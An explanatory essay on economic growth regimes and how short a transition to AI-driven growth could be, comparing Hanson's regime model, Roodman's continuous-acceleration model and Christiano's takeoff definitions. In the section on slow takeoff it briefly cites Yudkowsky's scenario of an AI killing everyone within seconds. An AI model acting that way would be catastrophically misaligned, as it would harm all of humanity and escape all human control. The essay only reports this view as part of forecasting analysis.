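# How short could the transition to an AI-driven economy be, and how should forecasters treat it?

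## What would count as a short economic transition?

World output, or gross world product, is the total value of goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has doubled about every fifteen to twenty-five years in the industrial era. During the several thousand years of farming before that, doubling took most of a millennium. Some economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think that machines able to do most human work could bring another speed-up, after which output would double in a year, a month or less. A few of them also think that growth could reach its new rate within a few years and stay there for only a year or two. Many other economists expect AI to change growth over decades, if it changes it much at all.

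People in this debate often mean different things by the length of a transition. A "two-year transition" may mean that growth takes two years to speed up, that fast growth lasts two years, or that governments would have two years' notice. A forecast can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others.

### Growth rates and doubling times

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson describes world output as basically everything of value that people produce anywhere, bananas and submarines included. Economists add up these unlike things at their market prices. The growth rate is the percentage by which the total rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long the total takes to double if that rate holds. After T years of growth at a yearly rate g, output stands at (1 + g)^T times its starting level. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T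 gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

At low growth rates, dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth gives a good estimate of how many years output takes to double. At 2% a year the estimate is 35 years, which is almost exactly right. At 100% a year it is 0.7 years, although output growing at that rate takes one year to double.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after one year, as a multiple | Doublings in a year |
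|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| 4% | 17.7 years | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| 15% | 5 years | 1.15 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1 year | 2 | 1 |
| 409,500% | 1 month | 4,096 | 12 |

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate output doubles in about 23 years. Some writers use "explosive growth" to mean growth of 30% a year, roughly ten times faster, while others reserve the phrase for growth whose rate keeps rising. Monthly doubling would far exceed 30% a year, making output about four thousand times larger by the end of the year.

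Even past doubling times depend somewhat on how statisticians value new products. The economist David Roodman, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), counts a doubling of world output between 2000 and 2019. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in his post *Hyperbolic growth* (2017), dated the end of one doubling to 1995 and found the next still unfinished more than twenty years later. He used a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong that makes no allowance for new kinds of goods. A discrepancy of a few years hardly matters for the history of farming, but it would matter a good deal for a transition that lasted only a few years.

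### Growth regimes

A growth regime is a long stretch of history in which output grows at a roughly steady rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, calls it a growth mode. Output doubled about every 900 years in the farming regime (less than 0.1% a year) and doubles about every 15 years in the industrial one.

Many activities grow faster than the economy as a whole. Normally they slow down once the size of the economy limits them, as sales of a popular gadget do when most households own one. On Hanson's account, a new regime begins only in the rare case where a fast-growing activity reshapes everything else, so that total output starts to grow at that activity's pace. An investment boom in one industry, however large, is not yet a regime change in this sense.

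Economists disagree about what stays steady within a regime. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, rises by similar absolute amounts each year, not by the similar percentages that standard theory assumes. An index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. Philippon also found that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, confirmed the pattern across countries and periods and found that professional forecasts fit it too. These results concern only productivity. Total output also grows with the number of workers and machines, so it can keep doubling at fairly regular intervals even if productivity rises by a steady amount each year.

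Roodman's graph of output over twelve thousand years shows continuous acceleration rather than distinct regimes, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions appearing only as gentle undulations. If this is the better description, a transition from one regime to the next has no sharp beginning or end, and its length depends partly on where the observer sets those points.

### Changeover, fast era and warning time

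The changeover is the time growth takes to move from one regime's rate to the next. The fast era is the period for which the new, faster rate lasts. Warning time is the time from the first clear sign of a changeover until output has doubled within a year.

To see how the three relate, suppose output has grown by about 3% a year for decades and stands at 100 at the end of year 0.

| Year | Growth in the year | Output at year's end | What happens |
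|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 100 | Old regime |
| 1 | 4% | 104 | Changeover begins |
| 2 | 8% | 112 | First clear sign, at year's end |
| 3 | 20% | 135 | Changeover continues |
| 4 | 50% | 202 | Changeover continues |
| 5 | 100% | 404 | First doubling within a year; changeover ends |
| 6 | 300% | 1,617 | Fast era |
| 7 | 300% | 6,470 | Fast era |
| 8 | 3% | 6,664 | Something else |

In this imaginary world, the changeover lasts five years, from the start of year 1 to the end of year 5. The fast era, when output doubles every six months, lasts two years, from the start of year 6 to the end of year 7. The warning time is three years, from the end of year 2 to the end of year 5. Any of these three periods could correctly be called the length of the transition.

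The durations matter to different people. Anyone forecasting the world's long-run wealth should care most about the fast era, because most of the growth happens then. Output rises fourfold during the changeover and sixteenfold in the two years after it. If the fast era lasted ten years at the same pace, output would grow about a millionfold. A legislature that wants to pass a law in time should care about the warning, which, unlike the other two durations, also depends on who is watching. An observer who took the 4% growth of year 1 as a clear sign would have had four years of warning, and one who dismissed the 8% growth of year 2 as a boom would have had two.

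Hanson's projections include figures for all three, which are easy to mix up. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book about an economy of ems (computer models of particular human brains that behave as those people would), he projects a changeover of ten years or less, followed by monthly doubling for a year or two. In IEEE Spectrum, he estimates that if the next changeover were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Those three years are a warning time, and they are compatible with a ten-year changeover because growth could begin to shift well before anyone could tell the shift from noise, and could keep rising after the first one-year doubling.

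### Calendar years and doublings

So far all of these lengths have been in calendar years, but they can also be measured by how many times output doubles. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the terms people use for the arrival of powerful AI, calls the calendar version clock time and mentions "economic time" as an alternative that adjusts for the rate of growth. If output doubled every month for a year, that year would contain twelve doublings, which would take about 270 years at the 2026 growth rate.

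Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* illustrates the difference between measuring a transition in doublings and measuring it in calendar years. He was unsure whether acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075, but for the earliest date he sketched successive doublings lasting 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years. Each step counts equally when measured in doublings, but the last four together take eight and a half years, less than the first alone. He similarly argues that about half of history, measured in doublings, belongs to the periods of rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, even though those periods look like brief interruptions on a calendar.

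Which clock is correct depends on the purpose. Investment decisions tend to follow economic time. In Hanson's example, a one-year trip to Mars would make little sense in an economy that doubles every month, because the same resources would have multiplied thousands of times at home before the ship arrived. Pregnancies, school years and terms of office follow calendar time. A four-year term covers less than a fifth of a doubling at today's growth rate, but would cover 48 doublings at one a month. A fast era of a year or two could therefore bring as much economic change as an earlier era and end before the next election.

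### What "slow takeoff" means

The best-known attempt to define the speed of such a transition is Christiano's post "Takeoff Speeds" (February 24, 2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output manages a full doubling over four years before it ever doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast.

Output that doubles in one year also doubles over any four-year window containing that year, provided it does not fall in the other three. The test would therefore be trivial if the windows could overlap, so AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) requires the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins.

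The invented timeline above barely passes this test. Output goes from 100 to 202 over years 1 to 4, and the first one-year doubling follows in year 5. If growth in year 4 had been 45% instead of 50%, output would have reached only 195 and the timeline would have counted as a fast takeoff. But the timeline fails the companion test, because the first two-year period in which output doubles begins early in year 3, and output rose by less than 40% over the eight years before that. Two observers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the takeoff was slow.

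"Slow" is a relative word here, since a doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, some six times the current rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, but he was timing the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, not the growth of output. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that Christiano uses the word to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than an abrupt one because AI would be speeding up AI development throughout. Christiano's criterion also sets no limit on the length of the whole transition, which could take five years or fifty.

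Some possible futures fit the definition poorly. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* sets aside as "no takeoff" the case where growth never gets very high, perhaps never above 30% in a year. Output could then still double every three or four years, a new regime by historical standards, but the one-year doubling that marks the end of the warning time would never come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to arrive abruptly and to be lethal, raises a more basic objection. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) he says he expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, in which case output figures would give no warning. He would happily argue that no four-year doubling will precede the first one-year doubling, if an AI's consumption of the solar system counted as that one-year doubling.

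Forecasters disagree about whether the takeoff will be slow. In April 2025, the 221 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which uses Christiano's wording, collectively gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. The eight-year version, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61% with 45 forecasters. Both groups are small, and the April figure predates the AI advances of 2026, so the numbers are better evidence of disagreement than of the actual odds.

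### What can follow a fast era

A regime change can slow growth as well as speed it up. In the invented timeline, growth finally returns to an ordinary 3% a year, with output about 65 times higher than before. Growth could instead speed up again, say from a doubling every six months to one every week, or stop, leaving output on a plateau. Output could also collapse. A 90% fall at the end of year 7 would be a catastrophe for the people living through it, but output would still be more than six times its year 0 level.

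The fast era lasts equally long in all four cases, so forecasters can't infer what follows it from its length. Hanson says only that "something else" would plausibly happen after a year or two of monthly doubling. In his earlier paper, he allows that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits on its size or growth rate, which would make a faster regime impossible. Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth to the long historical record, and in that model economic output becomes infinite around the middle of this century. He does not take that literally, but suggests that output may increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the human system may implode if rising economic activity destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

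## What do past changes of growth regime suggest about the length of the next one?

If economic growth comes in regimes, people have lived through two changes of regime: the spread of farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters who expect a short transition often use these two as precedents. Their main source is a model by Hanson, who fitted a formula to two million years of estimated world output and then asked what would happen if the next change were proportionally similar to the earlier ones. Other researchers see one long acceleration in similar estimates, with no separate changes of regime to measure.

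### Hanson's model

The numbers here come from the May 2000 version of Hanson's paper, which he revised several times. That version uses 54 estimates of world output, most of them from DeLong (1998). Direct estimates go back only a century or two, so DeLong inferred earlier output from population, assuming that populations grow faster when people are richer. Hanson replaced DeLong's earliest figures with two newer ones, which put the human population at about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

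DeLong guessed that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth since then by four to account for them. This assumption adds two doublings, about a fifth of the ten or so that Hanson counts in the industrial regime.

Hanson first described the history as a sum of exponential terms:

output = A₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + A₃ · 2^(t/D₃) + A₄ · 2^(t/D₄)

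Here t is time in years, each A is a starting size and each D is a doubling time. A term with a short doubling time can start too small to notice, but it eventually outgrows the others, and from then on the whole economy grows at roughly its rate. With four terms, the average error was 1.8%. One of the four, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, matches no obvious kind of economy. It seems to be there only because a plain sum cannot make the industrial changeover gradual enough.

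Hanson therefore replaced the sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to describe how easily one thing can stand in for another:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

In this formula, x is the old regime's contribution, y is the new one's, and a larger power a makes the switch between them more sudden. When a is 1, the formula is the sum of x and y. If a were infinite, growth would jump to the new rate the moment y overtook x. As a falls toward zero, the switch takes longer and longer. This version needs only three regimes and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%.

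| Regime | Doubling time (sum) | Began to dominate (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Began to dominate (CES) | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unidentified | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

The two powers differ greatly. Hanson's explanation is that farming mostly substituted for hunting, because they competed for land and labor, while industry complemented farming. Better farms freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farms.

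The formula implies how long each changeover took, which the table does not list. During a changeover, growth is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and the weight on the new rate is y^a / (x^a + y^a). For that weight to go from 10% to 90%, (y/x)^a must rise 81-fold. This takes about 6.3/a doublings of the new regime, since the old one barely grows meanwhile. For farming, that is 2.6 doublings of 909 years, or about 2,400 years. For industry, it is 67 doublings of 6.3 years, or about 430 years. Both lengths fit Hanson's looser description in IEEE Spectrum of "a few millennia" for farming and "a few centuries" for industry.

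The industrial half of the fit predicts faster growth than the world economy now has. In the fit, the new regime overtakes the old only in 2020, so growth should still be speeding up. The formula gives growth of about 5.7% a year at that midpoint, rising eventually to nearly 12%. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026, and continuing DeLong's allowance for new goods at the same rate would add less than one percentage point.

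### Scaling the precedents to today's economy

Hanson assumes that the next regime will speed growth up by about as much as the last ones did. In the CES version, this gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which he calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." But the precision depends on the choice of formula, as the sum of four terms gives anything from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson's earlier *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave a range of one month to four years, and the abstract of the paper's later version gives a doubling time in days.

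Hanson worked through an example in which the new regime has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the changeover has the same power as the industrial one. In 2040, growth is less than 0.4% above its old rate. The first noticeable change comes in 2041, when growth is 6% above the old rate (about 3.2% a year instead of 3%). By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040. The starting date is arbitrary, and a changeover beginning in any other year would look much the same.

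His three-year warning time, from IEEE Spectrum, is also based on the change to industry. He writes that output might grow a million-fold within two more years, which is about 20 doublings, or one every five weeks. He adds that the next change would be even more sudden if it were as rapid as the one to farming.

*Flexible Law Wins*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, uses a simpler rule. In the shifts to both farming and industry, growth changed "within a quarter of a previous doubling time". Output now doubles about every 15 years, so the next changeover should take about five years (3.75, rounded up). The rule describes industry fairly well but is very loose for farming, which took over in a few thousand years, whereas a quarter of a hunting-era doubling is more than 50,000 years. If "a few millennia" is taken as 3,000 years and "a few centuries" as 300, scaling the two cases separately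 gives very different answers.

| Precedent | Length of changeover | Previous doubling time | Length as a share of it | Same share of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 3,000 years | 250,000 years | 1.2% | About 2 months |
| Industry | 300 years | 900 years | 33% | 5 years |

The longer answer is nearly thirty times the shorter. Using the world's current doubling time of about 23 years would raise both by half, to a little over three months and nearly eight years.

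Forecasters could also scale the length of the changeover by the new doubling time, as the CES formula does. If the next regime doubled output every 2.3 weeks, a changeover like the one to farming would last about six weeks, and one like the Industrial Revolution about three years. The two methods roughly agree because growth sped up by a similar factor both times. They give different answers if the next regime grows more slowly than Hanson expects. With output doubling once a year, a changeover as gradual as the industrial one would take 67 years, so his short changeovers depend on the next regime growing extremely fast.

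The estimated length of the next transition depends more on which past transition is used as the precedent than on how it is scaled. According to Hanson, the right precedent depends on whether the new economy would mostly displace the existing one or work through it. Forecasters cannot tell which will happen from output figures that predate the transition, and Hanson's worked example simply assumes that the next change will resemble the industrial one.

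### Testing the model on the past

Hanson checked his method by fitting both formulas to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years instead of 6.3), but it put the midpoint of the changeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the timing estimates seem less reliable than the growth rate estimates.

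This test was fairly easy because by 1900 the Industrial Revolution had been under way for more than a century, so the data already contained the new regime. Anyone forecasting the next changeover is more like a forecaster in 1700 who knew only about the change from hunting to farming. By scaling that change to a 900-year doubling time, the forecaster would have predicted a changeover of about eleven years, but it took about three centuries. The forecaster would have done better on the new growth rate, predicting that output would double about every four years. The doubling time settled at about 15 years, or 6.3 if one trusts the CES fit.

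The model is also a poor guide to when a changeover will begin. If the industrial regime had lasted as many doublings as an earlier one, it would have ended in 1963, 1976 or 1996 on some of Hanson's counts, all before he wrote. Other counts give dates as late as 2162.

### One long acceleration

The rival reading goes back to von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, a paper about population that appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and cyberneticist, a student of systems that regulate themselves. He and his colleagues proposed that population N grows according to

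dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1+k)

Growth is exponential if k is zero, but if k is above zero, the growth rate rises with population, because more people can copy and build on one another's innovations. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the three fitted the equation to 24 population estimates covering almost two thousand years and found k to be about 1.

When k is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The doubling time is always half the time left before the curve reaches infinity, which it did on Friday, November 13, 2026. In 1960, 66 years before that date, population should have been doubling about every 33 years, and it was doubling about every 30. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the curve implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and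 every six months by the end of 2025.

That date has now passed. The population scientist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the choice of day was a joke, since November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and that von Foerster's paper gives an error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed population would become infinite, and expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold it in check.

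The error range runs until 2032, but the curve's prediction will still fail. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of Roodman's technical paper, reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Yet the population stayed on or above the curve into the 1990s, a quarter of a century after growth had started to slow. A close fit to the level of population or output can therefore hide a change in its growth for a long time.

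Roodman applied a similar equation to output, which he considers a better measure than population of the capacity to innovate. Put informally, it is

growth rate = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, δ is a small allowance for wear and tear, and B is the scale effect, which governs how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. Each shock feeds into everything that comes later. In some of his simulated histories, output takes off thousands of years earlier than it really did, and in others thousands of years later. He calls this a diffusion model, a type that financial economists use for share prices.

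When the model is fitted to data since 10,000 BC, the estimated scale effect is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. The model's median projection is that output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

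### How long is a changeover without regimes?

In Roodman's model, a single equation describes economic growth since 10,000 BC, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are runs of favorable shocks. Measuring the length of a transition therefore requires choosing one growth rate as its start and another as its end.

The equation gives a definite answer for any such pair. If we leave out the shocks and the small δ, 1/g falls by B every year, where g is the continuously compounded growth rate. Growth therefore takes (1/g₁ − 1/g₂)/B years to rise from g₁ to g₂. The results below use B = 0.55 and annual doubling as the end point.

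| Growth per year at the start | Years until output doubles annually |
|---|---|
| 4% | 44 |
| 6% | 29 |
| 10% | 16 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 30% | 4 |

On the continuous path, an observer who took 6% growth as the first clear sign would have 29 years of warning before annual doubling, compared with Hanson's estimate of three. By the time annual doubling is three years away on this path, growth has already reached almost 40% a year, far above any ordinary boom. The continuous path therefore has a much longer approach, though a more dramatic ending, with infinite output about two and a half years after annual doubling. It also easily passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, at least if no large shock intervenes, because B would have to be above 2 for a one-year doubling to arrive without an earlier four-year one.

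The date of 2047 is also hard to reconcile with recent growth. Under the formula, output would have to have been growing by 6% to 7% a year in 2019 to reach infinity 28 years later, but growth had averaged less than 4% since 2000. Starting from the 3.1% growth of 2026, output would take about 60 years to reach infinity.

Roodman's checks show that errors in the ancient data have little effect on the projected date of the explosion. When he lowered or raised every figure in line with its uncertainty, the median year moved only to 2050 or 2043. Recent data matter much more. When he stopped his series in 2000, the median explosion came in 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data moved the date 16 years later. With DeLong's output figures, also ending in 2000, it came in 2022. Hanson had fitted a simpler curve of this kind, which reached infinity in 2004. The projected dates keep moving later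 because growth has not accelerated as the curves predict.

### Which reading fits better?

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data available at each point and checking where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. With data up to 1700, output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile. The observations for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 are all at low percentiles. If the model were right, these percentiles should be evenly spread and independent of one another. Roodman takes the three consecutive high values as a strong suggestion that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

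Growth jumped to a new rate, ran ahead of the smooth curve of accelerating growth for a century, then fell behind as the curve kept bending upward, which is what people who believe in distinct growth regimes would expect. Output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, which is hard to reconcile with constant acceleration. A theory in which bigger populations produce more ideas also doesn't easily explain why industry began in Britain and not in China or India.

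Defenders of continuous acceleration reply that the model is coarse and history is noisy, so stretches of unusually fast or slow growth can easily last a century. They also object that Hanson's formulas have an unfair advantage because each has eight adjustable parameters, against four in Roodman's model, which makes it easier to fit the data. The United States was partly catching up with Britain and filling new territory. In Britain, output per person roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and rose about fivefold in the twentieth, which is a real acceleration but only about half as much as a continuous model would imply.

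Hanson reports an average error of 10% for the best simple curve of continuous acceleration, compared with less than 2% for his own formulas. This is weak evidence against continuous acceleration, because the curve has no random shocks and has to pass close to every point since 2 million BC. Roodman finds it odd that Hanson's sum, taken literally, implies that the seeds of farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors. Hanson also suggests a mechanism in which a new regime becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, but his fitted formulas do not include it.

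British data don't fully fit either view. Estimates suggest that total output grew about 0.6% a year from the late fifteenth century to the 1780s, and about 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. A believer in regimes can place the British changeover between the early 1600s and the end of the Napoleonic Wars, and argue that world output accelerated more gradually because industry took time to spread to the rest of Europe and later to Japan. But at 0.6% a year output doubles about every 115 years, some eight times faster than in the farming regime, and Britain had reached that rate before the supposed changeover began. British growth also kept rising long afterward, from about 1% a year in the 1780s to more than 3% at times in the twentieth century, and slow diffusion between countries cannot explain this gradual acceleration because industry started in Britain.

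On balance, the evidence for a distinct step is better for farming than for industry. Farming and foraging are separate sources of food, and farming can overtake foraging fairly abruptly. The Industrial Revolution looks more like a break within a longer acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration and allows that the truth may be a mixture of acceleration and distinct steps. It also argues that the choice between the two models makes little difference to whether explosive growth (growth whose rate keeps rising) is plausible this century, since a new regime could bring a similar speed-up. But the choice matters a great deal for the length of the transition, as the gap between 3 and 29 years of warning shows.

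### Past doublings that came without a slower one first

Without fitting a curve, AI Impacts searched historical estimates of world output for exceptions to Christiano's pattern of a four-year doubling before a one-year one, and found two. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

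Both cases date from the spread of farming. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because slower doublings preceded each of its faster ones. The period from 1300 to 1600 nearly qualifies. Output doubled in those 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before them, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

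One of the two changeovers thus broke the pattern, but the evidence is weak. The figures come mostly from DeLong. For the older changeover, AI Impacts had to extrapolate. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, and a doubling needed $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace. For the later changeover, population estimates around 4000 BC are uncertain by about 85% in either direction, according to the error ranges that Roodman uses. A doubling is a rise of 100%, so errors of that size could produce a false doubling or hide a real one.

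### What two cases can support

The oldest data are even less reliable. Hanson's hunting regime rests on two early population figures, and Roodman found problems with both. The first, ten thousand people, comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern humans descend, which may have been much smaller than the total population at the time. The second, half a million, seems to contain an arithmetic error. Multiplying the area by the population density in the original source gives 9.65 million, and the source's author readily assumed there was a mistake when Roodman wrote to him.

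The long doubling time of the hunting era may still be right. The older estimates that Roodman prefers rise from 125,000 people in 1 million BC to about 4 million in 10,000 BC, or one doubling every 200,000 years. But these estimates are also largely conjecture, and the two-month answer depends on them. If steady growth had begun a tenth as long ago, the doubling time would be a tenth as long, and the farming precedent would give almost two years instead.

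Even with perfect data, we would have only two past cases. Suppose that each changeover's length, as a share of the previous doubling time, is a random draw from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The lengths that the two cases imply for the next changeover, two months and five years, then give a central estimate of about one year. On this assumption, there is a 50% chance that the true length is between about three weeks and 17 years, and an 80% chance that it is between about an hour and several thousand years. The ends of the 80% range are implausible, but ruling them out requires knowledge about technology and the economy that the two cases don't provide.

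The precedents also reflect a selection effect, because historians and economists single out farming and industry for how much growth rose, and how quickly by the standards of the time. An equally large rise spread over many doublings would look like a trend, and probably no one would list it as a regime change. The precedents are therefore better evidence of how fast a transition can be than of how fast one usually is.

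If economic history is read as a series of distinct growth regimes, the changes to farming and to industry each took less time than the old economy took to double. For farming, the margin is so wide that even large errors in the data would not change this. These precedents are some evidence that the next transition could take less than the 15 to 25 years in which today's economy doubles. Whether it could take five years or two months depends on how quickly the new activity can grow and how much of the old economy it can replace.

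## Could the era of fast growth itself last only a year or two?

The shifts to farming and to industry offer some guidance on how quickly growth might speed up, and Hanson also uses these eras to estimate how long it would then stay fast. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which ems do almost all the work and the economy doubles every month or so. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about the book, he says this era might end within a year or two and that he doesn't know what would come next.

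His estimate comes from counting how many times output doubled in earlier eras. It doesn't depend on any particular disaster or invention ending the era of fast growth.

### Counting doublings

By the book's count, output doubled seven to ten times in each of the three eras so far. An era's length is the number of doublings multiplied by the time each one takes. At the farming era's pace of roughly one doubling per thousand years, ten doublings took about 10,000 years. In an economy that doubled monthly, they would take ten months, and output would still grow about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

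| Doubling time | 7 doublings (output × 128) | 10 doublings (output × 1,024) | 20 doublings (output × 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 1 month | 7 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 7 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 4 years | 28 years | 40 years | 80 years |

Hanson counts in doublings because he thinks a new regime becomes possible only once the economy has reached a certain size and level of technology, which a fast-growing economy does sooner. Overcoming Bias' *A Post-Em-Era Hint* adds that around the middle of each era, people developed new ways to calculate and communicate. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers mathematics and writing, and industrial societies the computer and the telegraph. These did not change the growth rate at the time, but it is hard to imagine the next era without them. Ems might find a better language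 for sharing brain states. Hanson calls these ideas "crude speculations based on a weak inference from a rough pattern".

The count of doublings is also rough. Only two of the three eras have ended, so the industrial count is still rising, and the figure for foragers depends on disputed population estimates for early humans. Hanson puts the industrial era's length at 160 to 240 years, or 11 to 16 doublings at 15 years each, which is more than the book's seven to ten. Slower growth at the start may explain the difference. The next era could easily last five doublings or twenty, but if output doubled monthly, the era would end within two years either way.

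The doubling time matters far more. Besides extrapolating from past eras, Hanson estimates it from how long machine shops and factories take to make machines that match their own in quantity, variety and value. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes Hanson's answer of one to three months. The supply of workers grows much more slowly than that today, but ems could copy themselves as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

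In a 2016 exchange with Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan gives monthly doubling a one-in-a-million chance even if ems arrive, because the economy would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". Hanson replies that people could have made the same argument against the jumps to farming and industry. If Caplan is right about the growth rate but Hanson is right about the number of doublings, the fast era should last longer. Ten doublings of four years each, for example, would take four decades.

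### How long the era would seem to an em

An em is a computer program, so it runs faster on more hardware. Hanson's best estimate, given on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, is that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a calendar month would feel to an em like about 83 years, and a year or two would feel like one or two millennia.

Hanson expects ems to fit a whole career into one doubling of the economy, so that what they learn when young stays useful. Growth would seem slow to such an em, because an economy that doubles every 83 subjective years grows by about 0.8% per subjective year, around a quarter of the world's growth rate in 2026.

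### Would a more capable AI end the era within hours?

Some readers think Hanson's scenario is not strange enough. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he says they most often object that even if ems come first, AI built by ordinary methods will follow a few hours later, making the age of em too short to be worth studying.

The objection depends on how fast ems could do research. Suppose a million ems work on AI, each 100 times as good as an average researcher and running at a million times human speed. If a thousand average researchers worked on AI before, progress would be 100 billion times faster, and work that would have taken three centuries would take a tenth of a second.

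Hanson starts from a much slower baseline. He informally asked experienced AI experts how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability. At that pace, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. The economy now doubles every 15 years, so it would double twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrived halfway through those doublings, ten would remain, and at one a month they would take ten months. This assumes that AI keeps progressing at the same pace relative to the rest of the economy, which his critics reject.

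His first reply is that an em running at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much as one running at human speed, so a million of them would use the resources of a trillion ordinary ems. A trillion is more than a hundred times the present human population. If the em economy began with as many workers as there are people today, it would need nearly seven doublings to reach a trillion workers, and more than 13 before a trillion made up just 1% of the workforce. Much of the em era would therefore be over before anyone could afford the project.

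Hanson also argues that research has diminishing returns. He writes that, in economists' measurements, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers produce about twice the progress. He adds that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research. If more researchers produced proportionally more innovation, countries that spend heavily on research should grow much faster than others, and they don't. He also doubts that copies of a star researcher would repeat the original's success in other fields, because researchers' expected output varies much less than the number of papers they actually publish.

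Diminishing returns alone aren't enough to make the em era last. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and a speed-up of that size still shortens three centuries to about eight hours, as the objectors predicted. The cost argument does more to lengthen the era. If the AI project employed 80 million ordinary workers, about 1% of today's population, and the square root rule held, three centuries of progress would take about a year. The length of the era therefore depends heavily on the share of the economy's labor that goes into AI research, and a race between companies or governments could push that share well above 1%.

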